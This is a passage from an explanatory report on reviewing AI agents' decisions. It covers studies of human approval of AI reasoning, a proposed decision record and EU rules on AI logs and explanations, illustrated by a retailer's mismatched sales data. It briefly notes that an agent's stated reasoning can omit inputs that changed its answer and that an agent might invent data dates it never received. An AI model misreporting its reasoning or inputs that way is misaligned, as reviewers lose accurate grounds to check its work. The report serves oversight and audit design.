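Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people without informing them. Their figures are more favourable to the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2. But that doesn't help a company that mainly fears wrong approvals. Only showing arguments on both sides noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong answers, and with about 100 such judgements in each group, the six-point drop could be chance.

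Two other studies support caution about written reasons. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people making decisions about tutoring followed wrong suggestions more often when the AI gave written reasoning, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people trusted reasoning mainly when they agreed with its conclusion, and were poor at noticing omissions. They may miss omissions partly because they fill in the missing step themselves. A manager who reads "1,200 sales" next to five days of cost could likewise assume the sales cover the same five days.

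Links from claims to evidence make people more wary, but may not change what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to edit two AI-written texts about Mars missions. Participants had ordinary links to source passages for one text and the PaperTrail tool for the other. The tool splits an AI's answers into separate claims, matches each with evidence from the papers, and shows unsupported claims and omissions.

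With PaperTrail, the researchers' trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, and their ease-of-use rating fell from 5.05 to 4.48. They kept about as much of the AI's text with PaperTrail as without it (0.75 and 0.73, where 1 means no edits). This score counts changed words, so it doesn't measure whether they removed more errors. If the retailer's manager reacted the same way, she would trust the agent less but still approve the transfer.

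### From the Minimal Explanation Packet to a decision record

People seldom read a whole trace, so several researchers want to put the essentials in a short record. The most detailed proposal is the Minimal Explanation Packet by Raza and colleagues. Besides the contents already described, the packet lists the options the agent rejected in its plan summary and has a field for estimated energy and computing use. That field could also hold the token cost missing from PubMatic's log. Each agent can issue its own packet, with links showing how the packets fit together.

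Software checks the packet before releasing a decision. It verifies the signatures, compares the hashes with the trace, measures how closely the agent followed its plan, and tests whether differences between groups of people stay within a set limit. If a check fails, the software alerts a person and undoes the action.

The shoe recommendation would pass the checks because the signatures and hashes would be valid, the agents would have done what they planned, and no group of people would have been at a disadvantage. The example packet includes the run's start and end times but has no field for the dates the data cover, so the retailer has to add one.

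The audit log should also have a field for warnings. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. The line "complete through Wednesday" in the sales file would be such evidence.

A record for the shoe case could have ten fields.

| Field | Entry | Who or what fills it in |
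|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Move $20,000 of next week's budget from video to search | Planning agent |
| Stated reason | "Search is cheaper per sale" | Planning agent |
| Figures | Video: $60,000 / 1,200 sales = $50. Search: $64,000 / 2,000 sales = $32 | Software |
| Period covered | Video cost: Monday to Friday. Video sales: Monday to Wednesday. Search cost and sales: Monday to Friday | Software |
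| Sources | Video sales file of Saturday 06:00 and three other files, with hashes and the run's identifier | Software |
| Gaps and warnings | No video sales for Thursday or Friday | Software |
| What would reverse it | More than 1,875 video sales | Software |
| Case against | Late sales could make video cheaper, and extra search spending may bring fewer sales per dollar | A second agent or an analyst |
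| Alternatives | Leave the budgets alone, or decide on Monday | Planning agent |
| Approval | Blocked until the manager approves this exact change | Advertising platform |

The fault is visible in the fourth row, which lists five days of video cost beside three days of video sales. The seventh row shows how much the gap matters, because video needs 675 more sales to match search and averaged 400 a day from Monday to Wednesday. The two missing days would probably add about 800 sales, enough to reverse the recommendation, so the manager has a good reason to wait until Monday. Without the seventh row, she might dismiss the two days of late data as unimportant.

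Software has to copy the dates of the period from the data. The planning agent should not fill them in, because it never received them and could easily write "Monday to Friday". If the feed gives no completion date, the entry should read "unknown", because a blank field would be too easy to overlook. The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested likewise marks a requirement as unknown when the evidence is insufficient.

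Because reviewers often miss things, the software should also block approval of any proposal that breaks the retailer's rule about matching days. The manager could still override the block, for example if a promotion ends on Sunday and she can't wait, but she would have to enter a reason in the record.

The retailer can test the record by adding proposals with known faults and counting how many the manager approves. It should also count the sound proposals she rejects, because a manager who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A yearly test would probably not keep her alert. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when an error-free task came in between.

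## European law: who must keep logs and who may ask for an explanation

The shoe retailer does not have to keep a decision record or the logs behind it. But the European Union is making some logs compulsory for AI systems that affect people's jobs, credit or rights. Its AI Act of 2024 calls these systems high-risk and entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions made with them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a similar right for decisions that software makes alone.

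### What a high-risk system has to log

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log has to capture events that matter for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- monitoring by the provider after the system is on the market
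- monitoring by the deployer while the system is in use

The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the company that uses it under its own authority.

Article 12 specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people in a crowd by their faces. That log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider must work out which events are relevant. A log might therefore comply without a copy of every input or the dates each input covers. Article 12 doesn't require the log to be tamper-evident either.

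Providers must keep the logs under *Article 19* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and deployers must do so under *Article 26* (European Commission). They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless another law, such as one on data protection, sets a different rule. A job applicant who complains in the eighth month could find that the provider and the deployer have both lawfully deleted their logs. Each must keep only the logs under its own control, so neither has to obtain a log that someone else holds.

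Article 21 lets the authorities demand the provider's logs. It gives no such power to the applicant or to another company in the chain.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs fall short of Article 12 where people and AI work together, because they list inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, while many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or inadequate review. The studies of human approval support the factual part of this argument, since people often approved faulty work. The legal part is less certain because Article 12 explicitly requires logs to identify the people who verify a result only for biometric systems. A provider could argue that lawmakers would have written the same requirement for other systems if they had wanted it. The European Commission plans further guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers,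 which could settle the point in practice.

### Dates and technical standards

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the "AI Omnibus"), entered into force on 27 July. The logging duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and elections, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

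The start date for the right to an explanation is less clear. Before the amendment, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave it as 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus left the Act's general starting date unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates, so the right seems to have applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. A deployer could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. Even if that argument fails, a deployer asked for an explanation before then may have no log to base it on.

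Standards bodies are still working out what a compliant log looks like. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes common capabilities and an information model for logging events in AI systems. Smith reported in June that it had reached its final draft (*Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). The European draft, prEN 18229-1, dates from May and appears in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It covers how to identify the events worth logging and what to tell deployers about them, and refers to the ISO standard for guidance, according to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*.

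Once the EU lists a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirement, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). In January, iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the ISO standard, which would leave less than six months before the duties begin. OpenTelemetry spans could hold the required events, but using that format does not bring the same presumption.

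### Job advertisements, elections and shoes

Annex III lists two uses that involve advertising. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and expressly includes placing targeted job advertisements. Point 8(b) covers systems intended to influence an election or how people vote, but leaves out tools whose output voters never see, such as software for organising a campaign.

In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines with examples. The job examples below come from its *Employment* and the political ones from its *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

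| Use of AI | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which social media users see a vacancy, using criteria such as age and education | Yes | It affects who learns about the job |
| Placing advertisements that present a company as a good employer | No | They are not tied to a vacancy |
| Targeting and delivering political advertisements | Yes | The purpose is to influence voters |
| Drafting slogans for a party to review and deliver | No | The system prepares material but does not distribute it |
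| Scheduling rallies or choosing campaign topics | No | The work is organisational |

The shoe retailer's agents recommend how to divide a budget between video and search, which is not a use listed in Annex III. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* notes that a system whose intended purpose matches no listed use cannot be high-risk under that annex. The size of the transfer and the manager's approval do not change this. By the same reasoning, a recruitment system remains high-risk even if a person signs off every decision. If the retailer asked the same agents to choose who sees an advertisement for a shop manager's job, the logging duties would apply.

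EPD, a group that works on democracy, had complained that the election category was too narrow because it depends on what a system is intended to do, and that even targeting political advertisements hardly seemed to fit. The draft addresses much of this complaint by explicitly listing such targeting and by applying the category regardless of who uses the system. EPD welcomes this in *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) but objects that software for analysing voter data stays outside the category when it only "informs". It wants the software included if its output feeds directly into messages to voters.

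That would make classification depend on where an output goes next. The draft already does this in part, because it treats several AI systems as one when their joint output materially influences a decision. Mondaq reports that this also applies to agents that coordinate linked actions, so a company could not avoid the rules by giving the analysis to one agent and the targeting to another. The guidelines are not binding, and EPD expects the final version by the end of 2026.

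### Five companies and one vacancy

Treating linked agents as one system does not determine which company is responsible for it. Suppose the retailer uses agents to advertise a shop manager's job in the EU, and five companies take part. Their likely roles under the Act are as follows.

| Company | What it does | Likely role | Must it keep logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Rents out a general-purpose language model | Neither provider nor deployer of this system | Not under Articles 19 and 26 |
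| Retailer | Builds a recruitment agent on that model and uses it | Provider and deployer | Yes |
| Agency | Uses its own buyer agent to set the audience | Deployer, and also provider if it built the agent for job advertising | Yes |
| Platform | Runs software that picks the users who see the vacancy | Provider and deployer of that software, if it is meant for targeted job advertisements | Yes |
| Data company | Exports an audience list from an ordinary database | Neither | No |

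Data Protection Report explains that a company can become a provider by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, or by using a general-purpose tool for one. If the retailer did either, it would have to assess risks, write technical documentation and register the system, as well as keep its logs.

Suppose the data company's export stopped partway and left out everyone over 45. The retailer's log records that the list arrived, and the platform's log records who on the list saw the vacancy, but neither shows why older people are missing. The reason is in the data company's export log, which the AI Act doesn't require the company to keep because a database export is not an AI system.

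Two provisions could help. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply tools, services or components for it. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The retailer could use this provision to obtain the export record if an audience list counts as one of those supplies. Article 26(4) requires a deployer to make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. Counting the ages in the list would have revealed the gap.

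### Two rights to an explanation

A rejected applicant could rely on either of two rights. European Commission's *Article 86* gives the text of the newer one.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Those based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Those a deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights |
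| Who must explain | The controller, meaning the company that decides why and how to use the personal data | The deployer |
| What they must explain | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences for the person | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 excludes AI used in critical infrastructure and applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right. In an analysis published by AlgoSoc before the Act's adoption, the author therefore questioned how much the article adds, but still expected it to be useful. Its clearest addition is for cases where a person makes the final decision. If a recruiter reads an AI ranking and then rejects someone, the decision may not be solely automated under the GDPR, but it can fall under Article 86.

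A person who never saw the vacancy is in a weaker position. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but someone left off an audience list may never receive that notice or know there was a decision to question. It is also debatable whether choosing an audience counts as a decision about each person left out.

Neither right helps anyone question the shoe recommendation, because it is based on sales totals and is not a decision about an individual. Choosing who sees a shoe advertisement involves personal data, but it rarely has a significant enough effect for either right to apply. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities give the similar example of an online fashion shop advertising to women of a certain age around Brussels. A person in the "running enthusiasts" segment can still use the GDPR's general right of access to ask a data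 company what it holds about her and where it got the data.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union set out what the GDPR right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy.

CK asked how the company had reached that result. It told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court held in 2019 that this was not enough. When CK tried to enforce the judgment, the city of Vienna refused to enforce it because it considered the explanation sufficient. The Vienna court that heard her challenge appointed an expert, who wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose her data, the formula,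 and the value it had assigned to each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice instead held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. A company cannot refuse to explain a calculation because it is complex. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the score it had sent CK differed from the result used to refuse her.

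The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a credit check requires 60 points and an applicant gets 54, including 8 for her address. An address in another district would have earned 15 points and raised her total to 61. The company could tell her that she would have passed with that address, without publishing the formula.

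With an AI agent, the company could establish this only by repeatedly replaying the decision with a different address. Handing over the full trace would not satisfy the Court's test, because few people could understand it. Sending the agent's stated reasoning would be risky. The law requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied, and the hint experiments show that stated reasoning can omit an input that changed the answer. Even if the applicant never sees the trace, the company needs it to prepare an accurate explanation.

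In the earlier SCHUFA case, the Court held that a score can itself be the automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A company whose agent only scores people could therefore have a duty to explain under the GDPR, even if another company's agent issues the refusal. Article 86 of the AI Act places the duty on the deployer that made the decision, which may know little about how a supplier's agent produced the score.

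BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. The article's wording does not guarantee this, because a deployer could describe the "main elements" of a decision without mentioning what would have changed it. The Court interpreted the right under the GDPR in light of the person's ability to contest a decision, and could interpret Article 86 the same way.

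### When the explanation contains a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could withhold further details as trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company can't simply refuse on that ground but must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's rule generally denying access that would reveal a trade secret, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

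The GDPR right belongs to individuals, so the retailer could not use it to find out why a seller agent had offered a competitor a lower price.

### Rules about the advertisements themselves

Two other EU laws require advertising records whether or not anyone used AI. Article 26 of the Digital Services Act covers online platforms, such as social networks, video-sharing services and marketplaces. With each advertisement, the platform must show that it is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears and who paid for it, if someone else did. The platform must also give the main parameters used to decide who sees the advertisement and, where possible, explain how to change them.

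A viewer of the retailer's video advertisement might learn that the platform chose her because of her age and an interest in running. These parameters are declared links, because the platform selects and describes them, and they don't reveal why the retailer bought video. The rule does not generally cover a magazine that sells space on its own website, so it leaves out much of the programmatic market that PwC tried to trace.

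Article 39 also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to keep a public archive of the advertisements they show. For each one, the archive must include the advertisement itself, the advertiser, the payer, the dates it ran, any main targeting parameters and the number of people reached. Platforms must keep this information available for a year after the advertisement last ran. The retailer's reviewer could use the archive to check when the video advertisements appeared, but not to correct the $50 figure, because Article 39 doesn't require the platform to publish costs or sales.

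Political advertising has stricter rules under Regulation (EU) 2024/900, most of which have applied since October 2025. Companies that provide political advertising services must keep records for seven years, including what they charged and who sponsored each advertisement. A company responsible for using personal data to target these advertisements online must also record the methods and parameters and tell viewers whether an AI system helped target or deliver the advertisement.

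A party's buyer agent could therefore fall under both laws. From December 2027, the AI Act would require a log of the agent's targeting to be kept for at least six months, while the advertising regulation already requires invoices to be kept for seven years. An investigator who arrived in the third year might still learn how much the party spent on each platform, but the agent's log might be gone.
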